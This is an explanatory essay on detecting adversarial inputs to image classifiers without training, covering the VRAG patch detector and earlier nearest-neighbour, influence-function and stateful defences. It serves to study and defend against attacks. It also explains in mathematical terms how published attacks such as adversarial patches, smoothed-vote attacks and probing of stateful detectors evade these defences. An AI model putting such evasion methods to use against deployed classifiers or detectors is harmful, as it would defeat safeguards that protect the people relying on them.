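# Retrieval-augmented generation as a training-free detector of adversarial inputs to neural classifiers

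## What does it mean to detect an adversarial input without training?

A neural classifier is a program that has learned from labelled examples to assign an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately altered to make the classifier give a wrong output. Attackers have reasons to make such inputs wherever a program makes decisions that nobody checks. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) mentions spam and malware filters, ad-blockers, filters for unsafe images, and the often-cited case of a self-driving car misreading road signs.

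A detector can protect a classifier by inspecting each input first and flagging the suspicious ones. Many detectors are themselves neural networks trained on clean and attacked examples. A newer approach does not require this training. The defender keeps a database of known attacks, retrieves the entries most similar to a new input, and passes them with the input to a large pretrained model, which classifies the input as attacked or clean. *Don't Lag, RAG* (Kazoom, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) proposes one such system, called VRAG (visual retrieval-augmented generation).

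### Two kinds of attack

A threat model defines what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without limits on those changes, an attacker could swap the picture for another, and no defence could guarantee anything. Researchers working on images mostly use two sets of limits.

Under the first, the attacker makes a small change spread over the whole input, called a norm-bounded perturbation. Let I be the image, y its correct label, f the classifier, and ℓ a loss, that is, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves

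$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon} \ell(f(I+\delta),\, y)$$

The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of the change, and the budget ε caps it. With the ℓ∞ norm, a common choice for images, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attacker who has the network's parameters can compute how the loss responds to each pixel, shift every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, trim the total change to fit the budget, and repeat. Very small budgets are enough to fool networks such as CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) reports that ten such steps with a budget of 1/255, one brightness level on the usual scale, cut CLIP's accuracy on a set of food photographs from 83.9% to 0.7%.

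The budget stands in for the requirement that the picture still show the same thing. Carlini and colleagues admit that it matches real threats poorly, since few real attackers need to stay within it. They defend it because it is precise and because a classifier that fails against these small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too.

The other threat model gives the attacker a small region and lets them do anything inside it. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker and laid it on a table beside a banana. Before, the classifier had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence; afterwards it labelled it "toaster" with 99%. In symbols, the attacked image is

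$$I' = I \odot (1-M) + P \odot M$$

where P is the patch, M is a mask with the value 1 where the patch lies and 0 everywhere else, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Outside the mask the image stays as it was. Inside it the patch replaces the image entirely, and no ε limits the pixel values. A patch of 50 by 50 pixels covers about 5% of an image of 224 by 224.

To make a patch that works in scenes the attacker has never photographed, Brown and colleagues optimised it over many images at once:

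$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,t,l}\left[\log \Pr(\hat{y} \mid A(p,x,l,t))\right]$$

Here A pastes the patch p into the image x at location l after a rotation or rescaling t, and ŷ is the class the attacker wants. Because the patch must succeed on average over all these cases, it depends little on any one background, and anybody can print it and use it. They believe the patch works because a classifier that must name one object in a cluttered scene learns to pick the most salient one, and the patch is more salient than any real object. A defender can cut out the patch, store it and compare new images with it because it has a definite location and appearance, whereas a norm-bounded perturbation has no such region.

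### Label, repair or flag

A defence can try to get the right label in spite of the attack. The standard method is adversarial training, which trains the classifier to label attacked examples correctly. A defence can also repair the input, for instance by smoothing or denoising it, and pass it to an unchanged classifier. Or it can flag the input and abstain from labelling it. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) treats detection as a separate task and argues that a detector is useful even alongside a robust classifier, because when the robust classifier and the ordinary one disagree about an image, somebody needs to know whether an attack is the reason.

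Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that when perturbations are limited by a distance, detecting adversarial inputs is hardly easier than classifying them, even though flagging an input requires less than labelling it. He defines a detector as a classifier with one extra output, "reject". A detector is robust for a given image if it labels the clean image correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either rejects it or still labels it correctly. The condition on the clean image rules out a detector that rejects everything.

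Such a detector, if it exists, can be turned into a classifier that withstands attacks of size ε/2. Given an image altered by at most ε/2, the classifier uses the detector's label if the detector accepts the image. Otherwise, it searches all images within ε/2 of the altered one until the detector accepts one, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds because the clean image is within range. Any image it finds is at most ε from the clean image, so the detector's label for it must be right. A similar construction turns a robust classifier into a detector.

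This search would take far too much computation to run on a real network. Tramèr uses it to check whether detection claims are plausible. He examined 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any that existed. The proof does not carry over directly to patches, because it depends on two small changes adding up to one change of at most twice the size, and two patches in different corners of an image do not make one larger patch.

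### How to score a detector

A detector's detection rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. Papers differ on which attacked inputs they include in the detection rate. Aldahdooh and colleagues count only the attacks that change the classifier's output. If 80 of 100 attacked images change the output, and the detector flags 76 of those 80 and 4 of the other 20, the detection rate is 95% by their count and 80% over all attacked images.

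Balanced accuracy combines both kinds of error by averaging the detection rate with the share of clean inputs that the detector lets through:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\text{detection rate} + (1 - \text{false-alarm rate})\right]$$

On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, this score is the same as ordinary accuracy. Kazoom and colleagues use such a set, with 200 clean and 200 attacked images. A detector that always answers "clean" gets only the 200 clean images right, so it scores 50% without detecting anything. The baseline on such a test is therefore 50%, and a detector that scores 55% or 60% is close to useless.

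| Detector | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Balanced accuracy | Ordinary accuracy when 1% of inputs carry an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "clean" | 0% | 0% | 50% | 99% |
| Always answers "attacked" | 100% | 100% | 50% | 1% |
| Flags 90% of attacked and 10% of clean inputs | 90% | 10% | 90% | 90% |

When attacks are rare, ordinary accuracy can rank the useless detector first, as the last column shows. Most detectors have an adjustable threshold, which trades missed attacks against false alarms. Carlini and colleagues therefore ask for a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which usually plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (ROC-AUC) is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing.

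All these figures depend on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has complete knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most send it inputs and observe the outputs. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is complete, using knowledge of that defence. An attack can be white-box towards the classifier and still ignore the detector, and Carlini and colleagues consider a test against such attacks "of very limited utility". The results of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) support this view. In that paper, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tried adaptive attacks themselves.

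### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To look up similar attacks, a program needs a measure of similarity. Retrieval systems compare embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers, or vector, that a pretrained network called an encoder assigns to an image, an image region or a text. Similar items get vectors that are close together. Comparing raw pixels works badly because shifting a picture slightly changes nearly all of them.

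Kazoom and colleagues use CLIP as their encoder. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Each training step used a batch of N pairs and adjusted both encoders to make the encodings of the N matching pairs more similar and those of the N² − N mismatched pairs less similar. Each batch had 32,768 pairs, so each step involved over a billion comparisons.

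The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives the formula for an image and a caption, and it is the same for any two vectors u and v:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The numerator is the dot product (multiply the vectors entry by entry and add up), and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Take u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3). The dot product is 3·4 + 4·3 = 24, both vectors have length 5, and the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96. Doubling u to (6, 8) leaves the cosine at 0.96 because it depends only on direction. For u and (4, −3), the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so the cosine is 0, which indicates no similarity. The calculation is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. A similarity threshold τ sets how high the cosine must be to count as a match. Kazoom and colleagues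 set τ at 0.77, an angle of about 40 degrees.

CLIP learned from captions, which describe what a picture shows, and its training objective did not single out tampered images. Only experiments can show whether two attacked images end up close together in its embedding space.

### Prompting and retrieval-augmented generation

After the lookup, a vision-language model (VLM) makes the decision. The literature often calls CLIP a VLM too, but in a detector CLIP only produces vectors, while the VLM takes images and text together and outputs text. A user can prompt the VLM in two ways, which *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) distinguishes for language models. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, such as "Does this image contain an adversarial patch?", while a few-shot prompt also contains some solved examples. Neither changes the model's weights, and the examples affect only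 the answer to that prompt.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of choosing what to put into the prompt. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, introduced it for answering questions from Wikipedia. They cut the encyclopedia into 21 million passages of 100 words and computed an embedding for each. For every question x, a retriever embeds the question and picks the few passages z whose embeddings have the largest dot product with it. A text generator with 400 million parameters then receives the question joined to a passage and produces an answer y. One version of the system weights the answers by how well each passage matched:

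$$p(y \mid x) \approx \sum_{z \,\in\, \text{top-}k} p(z \mid x)\; p(y \mid x, z)$$

Lewis and colleagues also used the system as a classifier, which is closer to what a detector does. The task was to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, refutes it or does not settle it. The system classified 72.5% of claims correctly with retrieval, against 64.0% for a generator without retrieval. They also showed that replacing the stored passages can update the system's knowledge without retraining. This appeals to defenders because they could respond to a new attack by adding a few examples to a database.

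The original RAG, however, required training. Lewis and colleagues fine-tuned the question encoder and the generator together and kept only the passage encoder and its index fixed. Without that fine-tuning, a detector relies on the pretrained model to make good use of the examples in its prompt.

### What "training-free" excludes and what it still requires

Fu and Zhang sort the defences of vision-language models by whether and when parameters change. Some methods update parameters during training, others adapt them as each test input arrives, and training-free methods leave them unchanged. The training-free methods in their survey all repair adversarial inputs or their representations. One adds a counter-perturbation to the image, for example, and another cleans up the embedding. But "training-free" means only that the defence doesn't change parameters, so such a defence may also flag adversarial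 inputs instead of repairing them.

A training-free detector does not update any weights for the defence. The protected classifier stays as it is, the encoder and the VLM are not fine-tuned, and no separate detection network is trained on attacks. But the detector still needs a good deal besides training, as the system of Kazoom and colleagues illustrates.

A training-free detector still needs pretrained models, which somebody else has already trained at enormous scale. VRAG combines CLIP with vision-language models such as Google's Gemini 2.0 or open models of 72 billion parameters. It also needs labelled examples of attacks. Its database holds 3,500 pairs of patches and images, made by pasting patches from published attack methods onto ordinary photographs. Labelling them takes almost no effort, because whoever pastes the patch knows where it is, but an attack has to be known before anyone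 can store it. Kazoom and colleagues list the need for a representative patch database as a limitation.

Finally, someone has to tune the threshold, which takes clean images as well as attacked ones. Kazoom and colleagues chose 0.77 from a ROC analysis of similarity scores. They also compared five ways of writing the prompt and kept the most accurate. These choices fit the system to data, even though they set only one number and a few sentences, while training would set millions of weights. The resulting settings can work better on the attacks used to choose them than on new ones.

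## How did earlier defences use stored examples, and did they hold?

The main defences that compared suspicious inputs with stored examples date from 2018 and 2019, years before VRAG. They protected image classifiers that are small by today's standards, and none used a language model, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. The attacks on them matter more, because several target the neighbour search, and VRAG also depends on a neighbour search.

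### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into a new vector. An adversarial image starts out resembling its true class, so if the network misclassifies it, some layer must have moved it towards another class. *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) proposes a defence, DkNN, that looks for this shift. DkNN keeps the trained network and changes only how the prediction is made.

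The defender first runs every training image through the network and stores each layer's output together with the image's label. When a new input x arrives, the defender runs it through the network as well. At each layer λ, a search finds the k training images whose outputs are closest to that of x by cosine similarity. The labels of these neighbours form a collection Ω_λ. For each candidate label j, a nonconformity score counts the neighbours, over all l layers, that have a different label:

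$$\alpha(x,j) = \sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} \left|\{\, i \in \Omega_\lambda : i \neq j \,\}\right|$$

A high count means that the training data lend the label little support. How high is too high depends on the task, since even clean images have some neighbours from other classes. The defender therefore sets aside a calibration set of labelled clean images that played no part in training, and computes each one's score for its true label. Let A be the collection of these scores. The p-value of label j is the share of calibration images that scored at least as high as the new input:

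$$p_j(x) = \frac{|\{\alpha \in A : \alpha \geq \alpha(x,j)\}|}{|A|}$$

DkNN predicts the label with the largest p-value, and Papernot and McDaniel call that p-value the credibility of the prediction.

Suppose the network has two layers, k is 5, and the input is a handwritten 4. At the first layer, all five neighbours are 4s. At the second, four are 4s and one is a 9. Nonconformity counts the neighbours with a different label, so it is 1 for the label 4 and 9 for the label 9. Suppose ten calibration images scored 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2 and 4. Four of them scored 1 or more, so the p-value of the label 4 is 4/10 = 0.4. None scored 9 or more, so the p-value of the label 9 is 0. DkNN predicts a 4 with a credibility of 0.4. If all ten neighbours had been 4s, the credibility would have been 1, so one neighbour can change the credibility greatly when most clean images have neighbours that all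 share a label.

Now suppose an attacker alters the image so that its five neighbours at the first layer are still 4s, but its five at the second are 9s. The labels 4 and 9 then each have a nonconformity of 5. No calibration image scored that high, so the credibility is 0, and the defender has reason to reject the input.

Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN on handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and traffic signs, using 75 neighbours per layer and 750 to 850 calibration images. On clean images, its accuracy stayed within 0.3 percentage points of the original network's. Its gains under attack varied widely. On MNIST, an attack of 100 small gradient steps left the plain network with 0.7% accuracy and DkNN with 16.8%. Against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which searches for a very small change, DkNN raised accuracy from 0.7% to 94.4%. Papernot and McDaniel think this is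 probably because the attack leaves many of the image's neighbours in the correct class.

They emphasised credibility more than accuracy. Most attacked traffic signs had a credibility below 0.5, whereas the plain network often assigned its wrong answers a probability above 0.9. However, they did not build a detector with a fixed credibility cut-off.

Papernot and McDaniel also tried an adaptive attack, which alters an input until its first-layer output resembles that of a "guide" image from another class. This fooled DkNN on 19.6% of the MNIST images and 70.0% of the house numbers. They found this encouraging because the successful images looked ambiguous to humans, or even like the wrong digit. But 70% is a high success rate, and the attack was harder than necessary, since it tried to match one particular image when any group of neighbours from the wrong class would do.

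### The attack on the neighbour search

Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, built an attack that directly targets the neighbours' votes. This is difficult for gradient-based attacks because only the k nearest stored images vote, and a tiny change to the input usually leaves every vote unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so it doesn't indicate how to change the input.

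Their solution was to replace the all-or-nothing vote with a smooth curve. Let η_λ be the typical distance at layer λ between an image and its k-th nearest neighbour. A stored image gets a vote if it lies closer than η_λ. The attack passes the difference between the two distances through a sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−4t)), which is near 0 for images well inside the limit and near 1 for images well outside it. An image 0.5 inside the limit gets a value of 0.12, and one 0.5 outside gets 0.88. The attacker then looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

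$$\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{\lambda=1}^{l} w_i\,\sigma\!\left(\|f_\lambda(x_i) - f_\lambda(x+\delta)\|_2 - \eta_\lambda\right)$$

within a budget. Here f_λ is the output of layer λ, and x₁ to x_m are stored images near the input. The weight w_i is 1 for an image of the class the attacker wants and −1 for an image of the correct class. Minimising the sum pulls the wanted images inside the limit and pushes the correct ones out. Because the curve is smooth, ordinary gradient descent can do this.

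Sitawarin and Wagner rebuilt DkNN for MNIST and ran both their own attack and the guide-image attack against it. The test was white-box, and the attacker also had the training images and the calibration set. The table's figures for the change size and credibility of attacked images are averages over successful attacks only.

| Images | DkNN accuracy | Mean size of change (ℓ2) | Mean credibility |
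|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.83% | none | 0.66 |
| Guide-image attack, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 88.91% | 2.66 | 0.08 |
| Smoothed-vote attack, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 17.44% | 3.48 | 0.10 |
| Smoothed-vote attack, small ℓ2 change | 0.00% | 2.16 | 0.05 |
| Smoothed-vote attack, larger ℓ2 change | 0.59% | 3.38 | 0.38 |

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, a fifth of the range from black to white, the guide-image attack hardly hurt DkNN, but the smoothed-vote attack succeeded on most images. DkNN had seemed robust largely because it had been tested against a weak attack.

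Credibility withstood the attack better than accuracy did. Most of the attacked images scored below 0.1, so a defender could reject everything under that value. However, this threshold also rejected nearly 8 in every 100 clean digits that DkNN would have labelled correctly, which cut accuracy on clean images from 98.83% to 91.15%. It still let through 28% of the adversarial images with a budget of 0.2 and 43% of those with a budget of 0.3, even though the attack did not try to raise credibility.

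A year later, *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models* (Sitawarin and Wagner, 2020) improved the attack. As it alters the image, the new version recalculates which stored images are nearby and how close one must be to count as a neighbour. It succeeded on all 100 MNIST images tested. The average ℓ2 change needed was 1.75, compared with 1.40 for the same network without any defence, so DkNN increased the required change by about a quarter. An adversarially trained network needed a change of 2.83.

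The same experiments contain the best evidence in DkNN's favour. When Sitawarin and Wagner required a credibility of at least 0.275, the average change grew to 3.39, and at the maximum credibility of 1 it was 4.03. Changes that large are clearly visible on a digit and include features of the wrong class. The researchers concluded that credibility might be a good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but warned that a better attack could prove this wrong. The filter would be less attractive on house numbers and traffic signs, where more clean images have low credibility.

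### Searching fifty billion images

DkNN looks for neighbours among the classifier's own training images. Dubey, van der Maaten and colleagues (2019), in *Defense Against Adversarial Images using Web-Scale Nearest-Neighbor Search*, used a far larger collection of up to 50 billion public images from a social media site. They reasoned that an adversarial perturbation moves an image away from the set of pictures a camera could have taken, and that replacing the image with real photographs close to it would undo this. The system labels every input and flags none, so it belongs with the defences that repair inputs.

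The system computes a feature vector for the input from one layer of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and finds the 50 database images with the closest vectors. It then ignores the classifier's answer for the input and averages the answers for the 50 neighbours, which the defender has computed in advance. Some neighbours show nothing that belongs to any of the classes. The averaging therefore gives more weight to neighbours for which one class clearly stands out. If ŝ₁ ≥ ŝ₂ ≥ … are the class probabilities of a neighbour in descending order, its weight is

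$$w = \sum_{m=2}^{21} (\hat{s}_1 - \hat{s}_m)^3$$

A neighbour with a probability of nearly 1 for one class gets a weight of almost 20, and a neighbour with equal probabilities for all classes gets 0.

Dubey and colleagues tested the system on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, with perturbations whose ℓ2 size was 6% of the image's. In their gray-box setting, the attacker computes the perturbation on the same ResNet-50 that the defence uses but ignores the neighbour search. In their black-box setting, the attacker computes it on a smaller network, ResNet-18, and hopes it also fools the ResNet-50.

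| Database searched | Clean images | Gray-box attack | Black-box attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain ResNet-50) | 76.1% | 3.8% | 4.6% |
| 1.3 million ImageNet training images | 47.1% | 28.6% | 31.2% |
| 50 billion images chosen at random | 67.6% | 42.7% | 49.1% |
| 1 billion images with relevant hashtags | 68.1% | 46.2% | 58.7% |

The lookup recovered a large part of the lost accuracy but lowered accuracy on clean images by at least 8 points. A database of one billion images with hashtags matching the ImageNet classes gave better results than one of 50 billion random images, although the comparison is not quite fair because the larger database had to compress its vectors more. Between databases of equal size, selecting images by hashtag added 1 to 4 points. Within one kind of database, each doubling in size added roughly the same number of points.

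Feature vectors from later layers gave higher accuracy overall, but those from earlier layers lost less of their accuracy as the perturbation grew. A small change to the pixels causes only a small change in the early layers, and later layers amplify it. But early layers also react to differences unrelated to what the picture shows, so the neighbours they find are less relevant. A defender who compares embeddings from the encoder's final output faces this trade-off.

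Dubey and colleagues then attacked their own system. In their strongest test, the attacker had the defender's database and feature extractor, and pushed the image's vector away from those of its neighbours. The defence offered little protection. It did better when the attacker had a different collection of images, but its accuracy fell quickly as the overlap between the two collections grew. Dubey and colleagues call this security by obfuscation, and argue that it may still be practical because few attackers could assemble the same hundreds of millions of images.

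The 2020 attack by Sitawarin and Wagner casts some doubt on the scheme. They rebuilt it for MNIST, where an average ℓ2 change of 1.26 was enough to fool it, less than the 1.40 that fooled the undefended network. Their version searched only the MNIST training images and gave all neighbours equal weight. They did not test the ImageNet system, and they say their result does not show that it would fail.

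### Influence functions

DkNN compares the labels of the neighbours. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, instead checked whether the neighbours are also the training images that led the network to its answer. The two groups should largely overlap for a clean input, because the network learned its answer from similar pictures, and should overlap less for an adversarial input.

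To find the images behind an answer, they used influence functions, which estimate how the loss on a test image would change if one training image had counted slightly more during training. For a training image z and a test image z′, the estimate is

$$I(z, z') = -\nabla_\theta L(z',\theta)^{\top} H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z,\theta)$$

where θ stands for the network's parameters, L is the loss, ∇_θL is the direction in which a change of parameters raises the loss fastest, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Training images that would lower the loss on z′ are helpful, and those that would raise it are harmful. For each input, the detector takes the most helpful and most harmful training images and records two things about each: its distance from the input in the network's embedding space, and its rank in the list of the input's neighbours. A logistic regression, a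 simple statistical classifier, turns these numbers into a verdict.

Cohen and colleagues trained the logistic regression on equal numbers of clean and attacked images, so this detector is not training-free. They suggest that a simple threshold on the distance to the most helpful images would work, which could make the detector nearly training-free. In a test on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, that distance alone gave a ROC-AUC of 0.998 against one attack.

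They tested six attacks, all designed with knowledge of the classifier but not of the detector. The detector's ROC-AUC ranged from 0.951 to nearly 1 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.962 to 1 on images of house numbers. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, it was at least 0.965 for four of the attacks but only about 0.75 and 0.77 for the other two. They also trained the detector on the simplest attack alone and tested it on the other five. Using only the network's last embedding layer, it scored between 0.87 and 0.99 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.70 and 0.93 on CIFAR-100, so it kept much of its ability on attacks it had not been trained on.

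The method is slow because each new input requires an influence estimate for every training image. To finish their tests, Cohen and colleagues had to use a random 10,000 of the 49,000 training images. They write that the method needs to become much faster before anyone can deploy it.

Cohen and colleagues offer only weak evidence for their claim that the detector withstands white-box attacks. They adapted a method from Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study, which bypassed ten detectors, by adding a term that keeps the attacked image close to the training images most helpful to the original. The detector's accuracy fell only from 91.95% to 90.81%. But those training images mostly support the original's correct label, while the attack has to move the image towards a wrong one, so the added term probably works against the attack. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack should have targeted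 the altered image's neighbours, but say they could not differentiate through the neighbour search. They did not try Sitawarin and Wagner's smoothed vote, which avoids that problem.

Recent work gives little reason to expect that a better distance measure would have made these defences hold. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tested a set of detectors that measure distances between a network's features, each adjusted to flag 5% of clean CIFAR-10 images. None resisted an attacker who knew which detector was in use and could compute its gradient. The test used large alterations, with an ℓ2 size of about 12, so it does not exactly repeat the older experiments.

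### Comparing a query with earlier queries

The defences described so far judge each input on its own. In *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) tried to detect an attack while the attacker was still querying the model. Their setting is an online service that returns only a label for each image. A black-box attacker has to learn how the output responds to small changes, and does so by submitting many slightly different versions of one image, which ordinary users rarely do.

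The service therefore keeps a record of each account's recent queries. It stores an embedding of each image, which takes less space than the image and raises fewer privacy concerns. For each new query, the detector finds the k nearest neighbours among the account's earlier queries and computes the mean distance to them. If the mean falls below a threshold, the service bans the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that it would flag 0.1% of the CIFAR-10 training images if they arrived in random order. They also trained an encoder to give similar embeddings to slightly rotated or shifted copies of an image, because a detector that compared raw pixels was too easy to evade.

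This detector makes the attacker open a new account after every ban, but it does not prevent an attack outright. Chen and colleagues measured its success by the number of accounts an attack would use up. The defence works only if accounts cost something. It also cannot detect an attack that needs no earlier queries, such as one the attacker computes on a different model and submits once. Chen and colleagues proposed combining it with a defence against such attacks.

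Later systems dealt with the cheap accounts by comparing each query with those of all users and rejecting it if it was too similar to an earlier one. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, showed that rejections and bans help the attacker by revealing which queries were too similar to earlier ones. Their attack first sends probes to learn how different two queries must be to pass, then takes steps just large enough to avoid rejection while still making progress. They tested it on four stateful defences, including the one by Chen and colleagues. The best versions succeeded almost 100% of the time against each defence, including the strongest, against which attackers' success rate had been close to 0%.

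False alarms are another problem. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) points out that similarity-based detectors may flag harmless sequences, such as stills from a security camera, which all show nearly the same scene.

### Clean examples and attack examples

DkNN, the web-scale search and the influence-function detector all store clean images. A detector using such a database flags an input that lacks support among the stored examples. VRAG instead stores known attacks and flags an input based on its resemblance to them. A stateful detector stores past queries, both harmless and malicious, and also treats closeness to a stored image as a sign of attack.

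In the simplest form of each rule, a clean database flags an input if its highest similarity to any stored image is below a threshold, and an attack database flags it if the highest similarity is at or above one. If both thresholds are 0.77, an input whose highest similarity is 0.60 in the clean database and 0.50 in the attack database is flagged only by the clean database. An ordinary street photograph with a well-known adversarial patch in one corner might score 0.85 in the clean database, since most of the picture is normal, and 0.90 in the attack database, so only the attack database would flag it.

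| Stored examples | Flags an input that is | Typical false alarm | Typical missed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | unlike the stored examples | a clean input of an unusual kind | an attack that moves close to clean examples of the wrong class |
| Known attacks | like a stored example | a clean input that happens to resemble an attack | an attack unlike any in the database |

Papernot and McDaniel's experiments show how a clean database produces false alarms. When they rotated ordinary MNIST digits by 45 degrees, DkNN gave the images an average credibility of only 9%. That suited their purpose, which was to recognise inputs that the training data did not cover, but an attack detector would have flagged these images even though nobody had attacked them. To avoid such false alarms, the database must cover everything users might reasonably submit, which helps to explain why Dubey and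 colleagues' results kept improving as they added images.

A database of attacks can be much smaller than a clean one because it does not have to represent the whole variety of normal inputs. To evade a clean database, an attacker has to bring the input close to stored examples of the wrong class. DkNN requires this at every layer, and on MNIST Sitawarin and Wagner could achieve high credibility only with visible changes. To evade an attack database, the attacker only has to keep the input away from the stored examples, and any sufficiently new attack is already far from them.

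## How does retrieval-augmented generation flag an adversarial patch?

Kazoom and colleagues released VRAG, their retrieval-based patch detector, as a preprint in April 2025. They presented it as a poster that July, at a workshop on vector databases within the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). One version of the paper has the footer of the main ICML proceedings, but the conference website lists it as a workshop poster. Workshop papers usually get a lighter review than conference papers.

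VRAG checks only for patches and gives each image a single label, attacked or not attacked. It does not use the protected classifier, so the same detector can protect several classifiers, but it may also flag a patch that fools none of them.

### Building the database

Kazoom and colleagues collected patches from three sources. Some were square, round or triangular, and others looked more like real objects. They pasted the patches onto natural images at random positions and scales, then divided each attacked image into a 5 by 5 grid of cells. CLIP's image encoder embedded each patch by itself and every cell that the patch overlapped. The database stores the patch's embedding as a key and the cells' embeddings as its values. A search of such a database normally compares the query with the keys and returns the values of the best-matching keys.

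Because the positions and scales are random, some stored cells contain nearly a whole patch and others only a corner of one, on many different backgrounds.

The detector divides each image into a grid because an embedding of a whole photograph mostly describes the scene. *DetailCLIP* (2022) reports that CLIP gets steadily worse at matching a text to the right picture as the largest object in the picture shrinks, and it also proposes cutting pictures into pieces. Ideally, a detector would examine a crop around every possible object, but the number of possible crops grows with the fourth power of the image's width. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains about 635 million rectangles. A grid of 25 cells requires far less computation, although its lines may cut through a patch.

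### Checking a new image

When a new image arrives, the detector takes these steps:

1. It cuts the image into the same 5×5 grid and computes a CLIP embedding of each cell.
2. It compares each cell with the stored embeddings and records the highest cosine similarity.
3. It keeps the cells whose highest similarity is at least τ = 0.77.
4. For these cells, it retrieves the matching patches and attacked images.
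5. It puts the retrieved pictures and the new image into a prompt that asks the VLM whether the new image has been attacked.
6. It flags the image if the VLM answers "yes".

In symbols, if C_r is a cell, f is the CLIP encoder and D is the database, the cell's score is

$$s_r = \max_{d \in D} \cos\big(f(C_r),\, f(d)\big)$$

and the cell counts as a match if s_r ≥ τ.

Suppose a patch on a wall in a street photograph lies across the border between two cells. The other 23 cells score between 0.45 and 0.70. The two cells containing the patch score 0.74 and 0.83, and only the second passes the threshold. The detector retrieves the stored patches most similar to that cell, along with photographs that contain such patches. The VLM then receives these examples with the street photograph and outputs "yes" or "no".

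The search takes little computation. If each of the database's 3,500 pairs of patches and images has one embedding, checking 25 cells against all of them takes 87,500 comparisons. With embeddings of 512 numbers, as in one common version of CLIP, that comes to about 45 million multiplications. A VLM with 72 billion parameters needs more than a thousand times as many to produce one word.

### What a similarity of 0.77 means

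Unrelated pictures do not score 0 in CLIP, so a score of 0.77 does not mean "77% similar". In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took 5,000 embeddings from each of three kinds of network and compared all possible pairs. The average cosine similarity was well above 0 every time, because the embeddings point in roughly the same direction, within a narrow cone of the space.

Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, measured how far CLIP's embeddings of everyday photographs lie from the origin. Let m be the average embedding and σ the vector of standard deviations of its entries. They found that ‖m‖ is 0.94 times ‖σ‖. This ratio gives a rough estimate of how similar two unrelated photographs look to CLIP. The dot product of two independent embeddings is ‖m‖² on average, and the squared length of one embedding is on average ‖m‖² + ‖σ‖². The typical cosine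 is therefore about

$$\frac{\|m\|^2}{\|m\|^2+\|\sigma\|^2} = \frac{0.94^2}{0.94^2+1} \approx 0.47$$

A threshold of 0.77 is only a little more than halfway from the baseline of 0.47 to a perfect match. The baseline may differ for small crops, pictures of patches or other versions of CLIP, so a defender who changes the encoder has to choose a new threshold.

Kazoom and colleagues write that values of the threshold τ near 1.0 are too permissive, but their pseudocode keeps a cell if its similarity is at or above τ, so a higher threshold is stricter. A threshold of 1.0 would keep only cells whose embeddings point in exactly the same direction as a stored embedding. Their remark would be correct for a limit on cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, because a distance limit near 1 lets almost everything through.

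The 0.77 threshold is probably a similarity, and the remark that calls it a distance is probably a slip, because the paper's formulas define a similarity and retrieve a patch when the score exceeds the threshold. A distance of 0.77 would correspond to a similarity of only 0.23. Two unrelated photographs typically score higher than that, so the detector would find matches in practically every image. Anyone who rebuilds the system should still plot the scores of clean and attacked cells before relying on the threshold.

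### Why small patches should be harder to retrieve

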